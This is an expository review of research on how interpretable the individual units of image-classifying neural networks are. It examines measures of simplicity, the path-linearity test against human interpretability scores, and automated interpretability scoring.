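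The direction in which the surfaces bend also affects how selective a neuron is. Suppose we add noise at right angles to a faint version of the neuron's preferred image. If the neuron is linear, its response stays the same however much noise we add. If the surfaces bend outwards, away from a blank grey image, the response falls, so the neuron is more selective. If they bend inwards, the neuron tolerates certain changes, as when some cells in the visual cortex respond to a vertical edge whichever side is brighter. Golden, Vilankar and colleagues (2016) proposed this link between inward curvature and tolerance in *Conjectures regarding the nonlinear geometry of visual neurons*.

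Selectivity poses a problem for the hypothesis that simpler units are easier to interpret. A linear neuron and an outward-curving one can have the same preferred image, and so the same feature visualisation. But the linear neuron can respond strongly even when noise almost hides the preferred pattern, while the curved neuron responds strongly only to images that look like its preferred one. The visualisation is therefore a better guide to the curved neuron, although the linear one is simpler. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* supports the link between outward curvature and selectivity by comparing model neurons with and without such curvature.

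### Simple to describe

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched automatically for descriptions of units. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes, using photographs with labels for each pixel, drawn from 1,105 concepts such as *water*, *river* and *blue*. For each unit, they marked the places in the photographs where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then searched for a formula that picks out the same places, combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They scored each formula by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the unit and the formula both pick out, divided by the area that at least one of them picks out. The IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

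The best single-concept label for one unit was *bullring*, with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 and suggested that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

We could therefore measure a unit's simplicity by the length of the shortest formula that reaches some chosen IoU. But many units may have no such formula. The average IoU was 0.059 for formulas with one concept and 0.099 for formulas with up to ten. Since IoU is never negative, an average of 0.099 means at most a fifth of the units can have reached 0.5.

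The search can also miss the best formula, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out, because Mu and Andreas extend only the ten best formulas, one concept at a time. The resulting formula may be longer than necessary. It also describes only the unit's highest activations, so La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, find formulas for several ranges of activation. A unit might have a short formula for its top range and need much longer ones for the others.

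The length of a unit's formula also depends on which concepts the dataset labels. For one unit, the search returned *cradle OR autobus OR fire escape*. All three have vertical rails, but the dataset had no label for that. Adding one would have cut the formula from three concepts to one.

This makes it hard to identify polysemantic units from their formulas. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Another 28 units were like the rail detector: the words in their formulas had little in common, but the things they named shared a visual pattern. Counting concepts can't separate these two groups, because someone has to judge whether the concepts belong together.

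*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) investigates superposition, one proposed explanation for polysemantic units. Images contain more features than a layer has units, so the network may represent features as overlapping directions in activation space. In the paper's illustration, a space with two units has separate directions for horses, cars and cats, and one of the units responds to both cars and cats. A direction can therefore be easy to interpret even if the individual units are not.

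Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measure complexity without using human concepts. They ask how early in the network a feature becomes available. At each layer, they fit a linear probe, which is the weighted sum of the layer's activations that best predicts the feature's value. R² is the share of the variation in that value that the probe explains. For a feature with a variance of 1, their complexity score is

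K = 1 − (R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ²)/n,

where n is the number of layers. If the probes reach an R² of 0.9 at each of four layers, K is 0.1. If they reach 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, K is 0.7.

Fel and colleagues computed K for 10,000 features of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. They used directions in a late layer rather than single units, partly because many units are polysemantic, but K can be calculated the same way for a single unit. The simple features included sky and sea colours, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features related to animals tended to be complex, and ears, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. The values of complex features also changed more when the researchers added random noise to the images, so K seems related to how steeply a feature's value changes with the pixels.

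K measures how much of the network's processing a feature needs, so it is a kind of description length in the network's terms. Fel and colleagues assume that every layer makes the feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. When this is false, K overstates the feature's complexity.

### Simple for a person to learn

Psychologists can measure simplicity more directly, by teaching people concepts and counting their mistakes. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) did this for Boolean concepts, which are logical rules about features with two possible values. A concept's Boolean complexity is the number of times features are mentioned, including repeats, in the shortest formula that expresses it. For example, "(a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b)" reduces to "a", so its complexity is 1. "(a AND b) OR (NOT a AND NOT b)" has no shorter equivalent, so its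 complexity is 4.

Feldman tested 41 types of concept with three or four features on 215 participants in six groups. The participants saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. For each concept, they had 10 to 20 seconds to study a screen showing which amoebas belonged to a new species and which did not. They then saw every amoeba again, one at a time, and said whether it belonged.

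Accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose. People also did better when the species had fewer members than non-members. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Boolean complexity also accounts for the order of difficulty that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found in 1961 for six types of concept. One type was easiest, another came next, three were about equally hard and one was hardest. Feldman calculated their complexities, in that order, as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10.

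"a AND b" and "a OR b" both have a Boolean complexity of 2, but people learn the first more easily. Feldman attributes this to fewer objects satisfying an AND. Boolean complexity does not penalise joining unrelated things, so "cat or car" is as simple by this measure as "cat or dog".

In the commentary *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but asked how far it extends beyond Boolean concepts. It extends at least a little, since Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also accounted well for how people learn a wide range of two-dimensional categories, including very irregular ones.

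The choice of basic features is a harder problem for applying the result to networks. In this line of research, as Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe it, complexity depends on how a concept combines simple perceptual features. Feldman chose those features when he designed the amoebas, but photographs don't come with a set list of features. A dog detector has a complexity of 1 if "dog" is one of the viewer's basic features, but a very high complexity if the basic features are pixels.

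People also have expectations about numerical relationships. In an experiment with 288 students, psychologists showed each student a horizontal bar and asked them to set the height of a vertical bar according to a hidden rule. The student received corrections for 50 trials and then did 50 more without any. The answers from those uncorrected trials became the training examples for the next student in a chain of nine. Eight chains started from each of four rules: a rising straight line, a falling straight line, a U-shaped curve and a random pairing of widths and heights. Of the 32 chains, 28 settled on a rising line and three on a falling line, while one hadn't settled by the end.

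The chains reveal expectations because each student sees only a limited sample of the rule and must fill in the rest. In the standard Bayesian model of learning, a learner's belief in a hypothesis h after seeing data d is

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h),

where p(h) is how plausible the learner found h beforehand. Each student's answers mix the evidence with these prior expectations, and the next student adds the same expectations again. In the model, the influence of the original rule eventually disappears, and each hypothesis appears as often as p(h) implies. The fact that even U-shaped and random rules usually turned into rising lines therefore suggests that people strongly expect such lines.

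### What expectations add to the theorems

Such expectations could supply the premise that the theorems lack. A person who expects straight lines doesn't consider all functions with the same extremes equally likely. If they learn that a one-pixel unit outputs 0 for black and 1 for white, they will predict an activation of 0.3 at brightness 0.3.

Suppose the unit actually stays at 0 until brightness c and then rises in a straight line to 1. The person's largest error is c, and their average error over all brightnesses is c/2. Both errors shrink to zero as the unit gets closer to a straight line, so simpler units are easier for this person to predict. A shared expectation of linearity would also explain why people are right about some units more than others.

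With more pixels, the observer needs some expectation about the weights as well as an expectation of linearity, because the units x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both linear and can have the same visualisation. Giving both pixels equal weight would be a natural default, but we can't tell from the experiment with bars whether people do this.

It is also unclear what people would expect the activation to be linear *in*. The students learned a relation between two lengths that they could see. Someone who looks at a feature visualisation probably expects photographs that look more like it to activate the unit more. But resemblance is not a linear function of pixels, since two photographs of dogs can look alike even if few of their pixels match. If people reason from resemblance, the units that best fit their expectations may be very nonlinear in the pixels.

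### Four test cases

The table shows how much the measures disagree on four kinds of unit. The edge detector is a single neuron, and "unrelated filters" means two linear patterns that have nothing to do with each other, such as a vertical edge and a patch of yellow. Fel and colleagues' results support the entries for the feature complexity of edges and dogs. The other entries are inferred from the definitions rather than measured.

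| Unit | As a function of pixels | Formula over concepts | Feature complexity K | For a human learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear filter with noise-like weights | Simple | No short formula | Low if the layers preserve the pattern | Hard |
| Edge detector | Simple | One concept, if the vocabulary includes edges | Low | Easy |
| Larger of two unrelated linear filters | Simple: two linear pieces | Two concepts joined by OR | Fairly low | Easy only with examples of both |
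| Dog detector | Complex | One concept | High | Easy |

The noise-like filter is as simple as a non-constant function of pixels can be. But people could not interpret even an exact visualisation of its weights, and the photographs that activate the unit most may have nothing visible in common.

An edge detector is simple by most of the measures, although Mu and Andreas's vocabulary of scenes, objects, parts and colours would have had no word for it. Its simplicity also depends on whether the unit is a neuron or a channel. A single neuron that computes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU has flat surfaces of equal response. A channel averages many such neurons at different positions, so it responds to an edge almost anywhere in the image, and its surfaces of equal response bend inwards. The channel is less linear than the neuron, but people might recognise it just as easily from a picture of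 an edge.

The third unit computes f(x) = max(u·x, v·x), where u might be the pattern of a vertical edge and v a patch of yellow. It is polysemantic, but hardly any of the measures would reveal this. It is convex and has only two linear pieces, with no curvature inside either. Even one weighted sum of pixels can predict it fairly well. If the two filters' outputs a and b vary independently along bell curves with equal spread, we can write

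max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

The first term is linear and accounts for about 73% of the variance, so a linear probe on the pixels would have an R² of about 0.73.

Feature visualisation can also miss one of this unit's two filters. If u·x is larger than v·x for the starting image, each step adds a little of u to the image, which raises u·x and, because the patterns are unrelated, barely changes v·x. The optimisation therefore never switches to the other filter. It follows a straight path and produces a picture of an edge with no sign of yellow. Someone who saw only that picture would wrongly rule out a yellow photograph that strongly activates the unit. Starting from several images could reveal both filters, but one cannot tell from a straight path that a second filter exists.

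An exactly linear unit can also be polysemantic. The unit (u + v)·x is affine and responds to both edges and yellow. Its visualisation shows the two patterns on top of each other, and the viewer has to work out that either pattern alone is enough to activate the unit.

A dog detector can't be close to affine. An affine unit's activations for a photograph and its colour negative add up to the same total for every photograph. A good dog detector should respond weakly to a photograph of a car and to its negative, but strongly to a photograph of a dog, so the totals must differ. Yet its formula has only one concept, and people already know what dogs are. Its high K and short formula show that two measures of description can give opposite results for the same unit.

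Anyone who tests the hypothesis therefore has to choose a measure of simplicity first. If a simple unit is one that people learn easily, the hypothesis is close to true by definition. Defining simplicity through formulas over concepts has a milder version of this problem, because the concepts come from people. Simplicity in the pixels, the notion used in the theorems, has no built-in connection to human understanding, so it makes the prediction informative. But by this measure the noise-like filter is simple and hard to interpret, while the dog detector is complex and easy to interpret, so the prediction can hold only as a tendency among the units that training produces.

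## The test of path linearity against human scores

Geirhos and colleagues tested their prediction on 84 units of Inception V1, using a measure of simplicity they call path linearity. They recorded how the gradient changed direction as feature visualisation altered a photograph step by step. An affine unit has the same gradient for every image, so the direction should never change. The more it changes, the less the unit behaves like an affine one along that path. They then checked whether people had found units with straighter paths easier to interpret.

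Geirhos and colleagues used human scores that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected with the forced-choice task for their 2023 comparison of nine networks. They took the scores from trials in which the reference images were feature visualisations, not natural exemplars. For each unit, they also took 20 of the ImageNet photographs that activated it most and ran feature visualisation from each photograph for 512 steps, which produced 1,680 paths in all.

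### Angles and distances

Geirhos and colleagues divided the gradient at each step by its own length, which leaves only its direction. If ĝⱼ is the direction at step j, the angle between two successive directions is

aⱼ = arccos(ĝⱼ · ĝⱼ₊₁).

A path of 512 steps has 511 such angles. The unit's average gradient angle is their mean, averaged over its 20 paths:

average gradient angle = (ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₅₁₁)/511,

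where āⱼ is the mean of aⱼ over the 20 starting photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also looked at only the first n steps of each path. With n = 2, a path contributes a single angle, between the gradient at the photograph itself and the gradient one step later.

Their other measure is the average line distance. They drew a straight line from the starting photograph x₀ to the finished visualisation x_N and measured how far each intermediate image xⱼ lay from it. They divided by the length of the line, so that long and short paths are comparable:

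dⱼ = (distance from xⱼ to the line) / ‖x_N − x₀‖.

The average line distance is the mean of dⱼ over all the steps and all 20 paths.

Two units that take two-pixel images illustrate the calculations. The linear unit f(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ has the gradient (0.6, 0.4) everywhere. Starting from (0.4, 0) with a step size η of 0.25, the optimiser moves to (0.55, 0.1), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.85, 0.3). The gradients are parallel and the images lie on one line, so both measures are zero.

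The unit f(x) = x₁x₂ is curved, and responds strongly only when both pixels are bright. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁). At (0.4, 0), brightening the first pixel does nothing, because the second is black, so the optimiser brightens only the second. After that, brightening the first pixel helps too, and the path bends. With η = 0.5, the first three steps are:

| Step | Image before the step | Gradient | Angle to the next gradient |
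| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.4) | 26.6° |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.4) | 12.1° |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.5) | |

The path ends at (0.7, 0.65), and its average gradient angle is about 19°. The straight line from start to finish is 0.72 long, and the two intermediate images lie 0.084 and 0.077 from it. Dividing the mean of these two distances by the line's length gives an average line distance of about 0.11.

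The two measures can give very different results on longer paths. Suppose the optimiser zigzags, heading 30° to the left of a line and then 30° to the right. The angle is 60° at every step, but over 512 steps the line distance never exceeds about 0.001. If the optimiser instead turns half a degree in the same direction at every step, the average angle is tiny, but by the end the path has turned through about 255°, and at its farthest point it is as far from the straight line as the line is long.

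A straight path also does not prove that a unit is linear. One counterexample is the unit that outputs the larger of two unrelated filter responses. Another is a unit whose activation is highest for one image, c, and falls with the squared distance from c. Its gradient always points straight at c, so with small enough steps both measures are zero from any starting photograph. But the unit is far from linear, because its activation rises on the way to c and falls beyond it.

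### The results

Geirhos and colleagues compared both measures with the interpretability scores using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if two measures rank the units in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A negative correlation supports the hypothesis, because a larger angle or distance means a less linear path.

| Measure | Correlation with interpretability score | p | Approximate 95% interval |
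| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient angle, first steps (n = 2) | −0.36 | 0.001 | −0.53 to −0.16 |
| Gradient angle, all 512 steps | −0.13 | 0.23 | −0.34 to 0.09 |
| Line distance, all 512 steps | 0.02 | 0.86 | −0.20 to 0.23 |

The intervals come from a standard approximation, not from Geirhos and colleagues. The approximation converts a correlation r to arctanh r, adds and subtracts 1.96/√(84 − 3), and converts the results back.

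Only the first few gradient angles correlated strongly and significantly with the scores, and including more of the path weakened the correlation. The line distance had a slight negative correlation with the scores early in the path and a slight positive one later, but neither was significant. Geirhos and colleagues reported the test in the main text of their June 2023 version and moved it to an appendix in 2024. The later version omits the figure of −0.13 and mentions only that including all the steps lowers the correlation. They describe the result as "very preliminary evidence" and call for more investigation.

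A correlation of −0.36 is modest. Its square is 0.13, so the early angle accounts for about 13% of the variance in the units' ranks. If the angle and the interpretability score follow a joint bell curve, then in a random pair of these units, the one with the smaller early angle has the higher score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the angle averaged over the whole path, this falls to about 54%. An early angle could help someone pick a batch of units that are somewhat easier to interpret than average, but it doesn't reliably predict how easy any single unit is.

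### How far to trust the correlation

The p-value of 0.001 is less convincing because Geirhos and colleagues did not choose this comparison in advance. They examined how the correlation changed with the length of the path, for two measures. A path of 512 steps allows 511 lengths, so there were about a thousand correlations to look at. These are far from independent, because an average over 100 steps is almost the same as an average over 101. If they amount to ten independent tests, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.001 even if linearity had nothing to do with interpretability is only about 1%, compared with about 64% if all the correlations were independent. The early correlation is therefore probably not just a result of selection. Its size is more doubtful, because the largest of several noisy correlations usually overstates the true one.

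Using n = 2 is less arbitrary than using a value from the middle of the range, because it is the shortest path that contains an angle. But the theory gives no reason to single out the first step. Geirhos and colleagues define the average gradient angle over the whole path, so the obvious test was to correlate that average with the human scores, and this correlation was not significant.

The evidence that the early steps matter more than the later ones is also weaker than it looks. One correlation is significant and the other isn't, but their intervals overlap a good deal. Whether the difference between −0.36 and −0.13 is significant depends on how strongly the early angle and the whole-path angle correlate across units. If they correlate at 0.5, a standard test for correlations that share the same units gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference, compared with about 0.07 if they correlate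 at 0.3.

Noise in the human scores, by contrast, weakens the correlation. With 30 answers for a unit whose true score is 0.7, chance gives the measured score a variance of 0.7 × 0.3/30, or 0.007. In a pilot study, Zimmermann and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.15 in the scores, a variance of 0.0225. If the 84 units vary by a similar amount, noise makes up about 31% of the variance in their scores. The correlation between the early angle and the true scores would then be about −0.36/√0.69, or −0.43. The angle would account for about 19% of the variance in the true scores, compared with 13% in the measured scores. The angle is also noisy, and correcting for that would raise the figure further. Selection may have inflated the correlation while noise shrank it, and we can't tell from a single sample of 84 units which effect was larger.

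### Other sources of the correlation

Depth in the network might explain some of the correlation. An image passes through more nonlinear operations to reach a later layer, so later units may well have larger gradient angles. If people also find later units harder to interpret, the angle will correlate with the scores across the whole network even if it makes no difference among units in the same layer. The 84 units come from many depths, because Zimmermann and colleagues chose each one by picking at random among the last layers of Inception V1's blocks and then picking a unit within that layer. Geirhos and colleagues report no control for depth.

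Depth could account for the full correlation between angle and score only if its own correlations with the two multiplied to −0.36, as 0.9 and −0.4 do, or 0.6 and −0.6. If they were 0.7 and −0.3, a correlation of about −0.22 would remain after adjusting for depth. Zimmermann and colleagues found that a layer's position had little relation to its interpretability in most of the networks they tested. That makes a very strong effect of depth unlikely, although their analysis used scores from natural exemplars, not from visualisations.

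The gradient angle may also include changes unrelated to the unit. Geirhos and colleagues made the visualisations in their paper with Lucent, an open-source library, using its standard random transformations. For the linearity test they mention only "standard hyperparameters", which probably included the same transformations. These resemble the shifts, rescalings and rotations that Olah and colleagues used, and Lucent picks new ones at every step. The gradient can therefore change direction between steps even if the unit is perfectly linear.

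The size of this effect depends on how fine the unit's pattern is. If a linear neuron's weights form smooth stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, and the image shifts by 2 pixels across the stripes between one step and the next, the two gradients are at 90° to each other. If the stripes repeat every 80 pixels, the same shift produces an angle of only 9°. The effect is weaker for a whole channel, because a channel applies its filter at every position and so its gradient largely stays in place relative to the image. But rotation and rescaling still change a channel's gradient, as do shifts that don't match the spacing of the layer's grid. If people recognise broad patches of colour more easily than fine textures, the angle could correlate with the scores for this reason alone.

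However, random transformations don't easily explain why the first steps gave the strongest correlation. The early angle averages 20 values per unit, while the whole-path angle averages 10,220, so random noise should have obscured the early correlation more. An effect of coarse and fine patterns should also persist throughout the path instead of fading after a few steps. Applying the same transformation at both steps, or averaging each gradient over many transformations before calculating the angle, would largely remove the problem.

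The angle also depends on the step size. In the example of x₁x₂, halving η from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the first angle from 27° to 14°. Unless the optimiser rescales its steps, doubling the unit's activations increases the angle, because it doubles the gradient and therefore the length of each step. The gradient of a piecewise affine unit changes only at the boundaries between pieces, so without random transformations a tiny step would usually produce no angle. The angle partly reflects how many of these boundaries the optimiser crosses in one step, so a difference in the scale of two units' activations can look like a difference in their linearity.

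The line distance has a more serious flaw, because even a linear unit can have a bent path if the optimiser keeps colour values between 0 and 1. For example, if the unit is f(x) = (5x₁ + x₂)/6 and the image starts at mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5), with η = 0.12, each step adds 0.1 to the first pixel and 0.02 to the second. After five steps the image is (1, 0.6). The first pixel is then at its maximum, so only the second changes until the image reaches (1, 1) at step 25. The gradient angle is zero throughout, but the average line distance is about 0.21, almost twice the figure for the curved unit x₁x₂. The correlation of 0.02 is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, since the line distance may simply be a poor measure of how linear a unit is.

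The paths that Geirhos and colleagues measured also differed from the ones that produced the images people saw. Their paths began at photographs and ran for 512 steps, which is Lucent's default. Zimmermann and colleagues had generated the reference images from random noise, over at least 2,500 steps. They also made the images for each unit as different from one another as they could, provided that the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. Half the reference images in each trial drove the activation down, whereas Geirhos and colleagues measured only paths that drove it up. A unit could have a nearly straight path from its top photographs and a winding one from noise. Such mismatches should normally weaken a correlation, so if the early correlation is real, the early angle probably reflects something general about the unit and not just how one set of images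 was made.

### Why the later steps might not matter

The whole path probably matters. If the gradient never changes and the pixels stay within their limits, plain gradient ascent adds a scaled copy of the photograph's gradient, which is the pattern that raises the unit's activation for a real photograph. If the path bends, much of what gradient ascent adds may be irrelevant to photographs. This can happen even when the angle at the first step is small, because small turns accumulate. Suppose the path turns by 10° at each step, each time in a new random direction. In a space with about 150,000 dimensions, the turns almost never cancel out, so the cosine of the angle between the first direction and the current one shrinks by a factor of cos 10° each time. It is about 0.47 after 50 steps and 0.01 after 300, when the optimiser is moving almost at right angles to its original direction.

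On this account, the average over the whole path should predict the scores at least as well as the first angle does, but Geirhos and colleagues found the opposite. This may be because the optimiser soon leaves the kind of image used in the task. The correct query photograph comes from near the top of the unit's range, as do the photographs where the measured paths begin. The first angle describes how the unit behaves around such photographs, while later angles describe its behaviour around images unlike any normal photograph.

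A separate experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives this explanation some support. They compared how Inception V1 processes photographs and feature visualisations, using the units in its last layer. Each of these units stands for one class, such as crocodiles, so it is clear which photographs it should respond to. If a visualisation excites the crocodile unit in the same way as photographs of crocodiles do, it should produce similar activations to those photographs in earlier layers.

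For each layer, they calculated Spearman's correlation between the activations produced by two images. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes. They used ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualisations each, and excluded photographs that the network misclassified. They compared only a sample of the possible pairs, because they estimated that comparing every pair of photographs would take about 1,800 years.

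In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0. A visualisation of the crocodile class resembled photographs of crocodiles about as much as photographs of flowers or pizza did. The similarity rose in the last third of the network, and two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Some of that rise is unavoidable because the optimiser works directly on a unit in the last layer. The low similarity in the middle layers is more informative, since these layers are supposed to respond to textures and parts of objects, which a good picture of a crocodile ought to share with photographs of crocodiles.

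Geirhos and colleagues suggest that silent units, which never respond to any image in the training set, may contribute to the difference. Between 2% and 4% of the neurons in the three ResNets they examined are silent. But Inception V1, the network in which they measured the difference, has only 11 silent neurons and no silent channels, so silent units can't explain much of it there. The difference seems to be that visualisations drive ordinary units in combinations that photographs rarely produce. The pixels differ too. A small classifier that Geirhos and colleagues trained to tell photographs from visualisations was right 99.5% of the time, even though the visualisations included many unfinished ones.

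If the 84 units behave the same way, the late gradients depend on activity in the early and middle layers that photographs don't produce, and we would learn little from changes in those gradients about the unit's response to the photographs in the task. But this is a considerable extrapolation. Geirhos and colleagues compared the processing only for class units in the last layer, whereas the 84 units are hidden, and some have only a few earlier layers in which the processing could diverge. The visualisations they compared also started from noise, and there is no measurement of how quickly a path from a photograph moves away from natural images.

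The explanation also implies that people benefit when a unit is nearly linear around photographs but not when it is nearly linear around visualisations. This is puzzling, because people in these trials learned about the unit only from finished visualisations. Perhaps units that are nearly linear around photographs are easier to interpret whatever reference images people see. If a unit's gradient changes little around its top photographs, other photographs with the same pattern may activate it in much the same way, which would make it easier for people to generalise. The early angle should then predict the scores from natural exemplars at least as well as the scores from visualisations. If it predicts only the scores from visualisations, a likelier explanation is that nearly linear units are easier to optimise and so have clearer visualisations.

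The later angles might also contain less information about the unit. In the example of x₁x₂, the angle falls from 27° to 12° after one step, because the path turns towards the diagonal, where both pixels are equally bright, and then stays close to it. If most units settle into a steady direction like this, their angles will differ early on but hardly at all later. But near a maximum, an optimiser whose steps are too long can jump past the peak and have to turn back, which gives an angle of 180° even for the unit centred on c. A simple unit that reaches its peak quickly could spend most of the 512 steps doing this, and so have a larger whole-path average than a more complicated unit. Comparing how much the angles vary between units at each step would show whether either happens.

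The difference between the early and whole-path results may be due to chance. Both intervals include −0.25, so the true correlation could be the same moderate value in both cases.

Repeating the test wouldn't require new participants, because Zimmermann and colleagues have made their data public. The data include scores for 84 units in each of six other networks, with both feature visualisations and natural exemplars. Researchers could fix n = 2 in advance, control for depth and compare the two kinds of score. If the true correlation is −0.36, a fresh sample of 84 units would give a significant result about 92% of the time, but only about 45% of the time if it is −0.2. The 504 units from all six networks would be enough to detect even the weaker correlation almost every time, if it holds in every network.

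## Other properties that might predict interpretability

The early gradient angle accounts for only about 13% of the variance in how 84 units rank for interpretability. If some other property predicted this ranking much better, simplicity might matter only because simple units tend to have that property. Researchers have tested several candidates, some on single units and others on layers or whole networks.

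### Layer position, contrast and sparseness

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether early layers are easier to interpret than late ones. In each of their nine networks, they averaged the human scores within each layer and correlated the averages with the layer's position. Most networks showed no substantial correlation. In two of them, a ResNet and a vision transformer (which cuts the image into patches and combines information across them), later layers were clearly easier to interpret. Both were trained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match images with their captions, on 400 million examples. The same architectures trained only on ImageNet showed much smaller correlations.

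Zimmermann and colleagues also suspected that a unit is easier to interpret when its activation is concentrated in one part of the image, because people can then see what is there. They measured the local contrast in each channel's grid of activations. Across the convolutional networks, the correlation between this contrast and the interpretability scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.14, so the two were not consistently related.

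Zimmermann and colleagues found that sparseness had no reliable relation to the scores either, although a unit that rarely responds might detect something specific that people can easily spot. They tested two measures of sparseness: how much of a channel's grid is inactive on average, and in how many photographs the whole grid is inactive.

The contrast result is a reason to be cautious about path linearity, which Geirhos and colleagues tested in only one network. With 84 units, a correlation of −0.24 has a p-value of about 0.03, so someone who had tested only that network might have concluded that concentrated activation makes units harder to interpret, the opposite of what Zimmermann and colleagues expected. Geirhos and colleagues found a stronger correlation for path linearity, −0.36, but its confidence interval includes −0.24.

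### Different tasks give different scores

A unit's interpretability score also depends on whether people see feature visualisations or natural exemplars. The two scores correlated moderately for a few networks, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no general trend. Noise explains some of the disagreement. If it makes up 31% of the variance in both scores, as in the earlier estimate, they would correlate at only about 0.69 even if they would agree perfectly without noise. Still, a property that predicts one score may not predict the other.

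People are also worse at judging their own understanding with visualisations. With natural exemplars, confident answers were more often correct than unconfident ones in almost every network. With visualisations, this held for two networks at most.

The choice of query images matters even more. With queries from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, people performed close to chance using visualisations, and their performance with natural exemplars also dropped sharply. Performance with exemplars fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. To check whether moderately activating photographs show a different kind of behaviour from the reference images, Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units. They found a single smooth peak for each, with no separate cluster of extreme images.

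The units that were easiest with extreme queries did not reliably stay easy with moderate ones. The simplicity hypothesis predicts that scores should fall less for linear units as the queries become less extreme. If a unit's activation rises steadily across its range, people who understand the top should be able to extrapolate downwards. The harder tasks used a ResNet-50 and its CLIP-trained counterpart, so researchers could test this by measuring path linearity for the same units.

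### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Human experiments are too expensive for testing many properties on many networks. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore automates the forced-choice task. Its machine interpretability score uses a simple model of participants, in which they pick the query that looks more like the strongly activating references and less like the weakly activating ones.

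To measure how alike two images look, they used DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers had adjusted to match human judgments. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query image q and a set of nine references E. The strongly activating query and references are q⁺ and E⁺, and the weakly activating ones are q⁻ and E⁻. The predicted probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]}),

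where σ is the function that turns 0 into a probability of 0.5 and large positive numbers into probabilities near 1. The machine score is the average of p over 20 trials with different images.

The only adjustable number is α, which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel set using 5% of the units with human scores. They give its value as 0.16, but DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 would keep the probability below about 0.66. Since they report scores of 0.99, they presumably divided by 0.16 instead. Suppose the correct query has an average similarity of 0.45 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while the other query has 0.30 and 0.40. The expression in curly brackets is then 0.25, and p is about 0.83 if they divided by α.

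Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared the machine scores with the human scores from the nine networks and found a correlation of 0.80 for single units. Each human score averages only about 30 answers, and the resulting noise limits how high the correlation can be. They used a simulation to estimate this limit at 0.82. The noise estimate of 31% used above gives nearly the same limit, √0.69, or 0.83.

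Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then tested the score on new units. In both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people to judge them. The highest-scoring units had an average machine score of 0.99, and the lowest-scoring had averages of 0.63 and 0.59 in the two networks. The human scores were close to these values, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between human and machine scores was 0.85, though choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation. The result shows that the score can predict how easy a unit is to interpret. It does not show what makes a unit easy, because they selected units without changing them, although they call the experiment causal.

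The machine score simulates the task, so it accounts for success in terms of how alike the task's images look. It therefore isn't an alternative to simplicity in the way that contrast or layer position is. If simplicity affects human scores with natural exemplars, it probably does so by making a unit's top photographs look more like one another and less like its bottom ones. This could happen with a nearly linear unit that responds to one pattern in all of its top photographs, or equally with a complicated dog detector, whose top photographs all show dogs.

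Nearly all of this evidence comes from natural exemplars, whereas the simplicity hypothesis is about feature visualisations. For visualisations, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared machine and human scores only as averages for whole networks, where the two correlated at 0.95. That is a weak test of how well the measure predicts scores for individual units. When they replaced DreamSim with LPIPS, an older similarity measure, the correlation for natural exemplars was still 0.98 across network averages but only about 0.5 across units.

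### Depth, width and accuracy in 835 networks

Because Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel did not have to pay participants, they could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using natural exemplars. The average score per network ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. The best units scored about equally well in every network, so most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. In some networks, a distinct group of units scored barely above chance.

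Interpretability varied with depth more regularly than the human data had suggested. On average, scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily through most of the rest and drop again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and interpretability was 0.43. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel report 0.85, but they calculated it after sorting the layers by depth into 30 bins and averaging each bin, which removes most of the variation between layers at similar depths.

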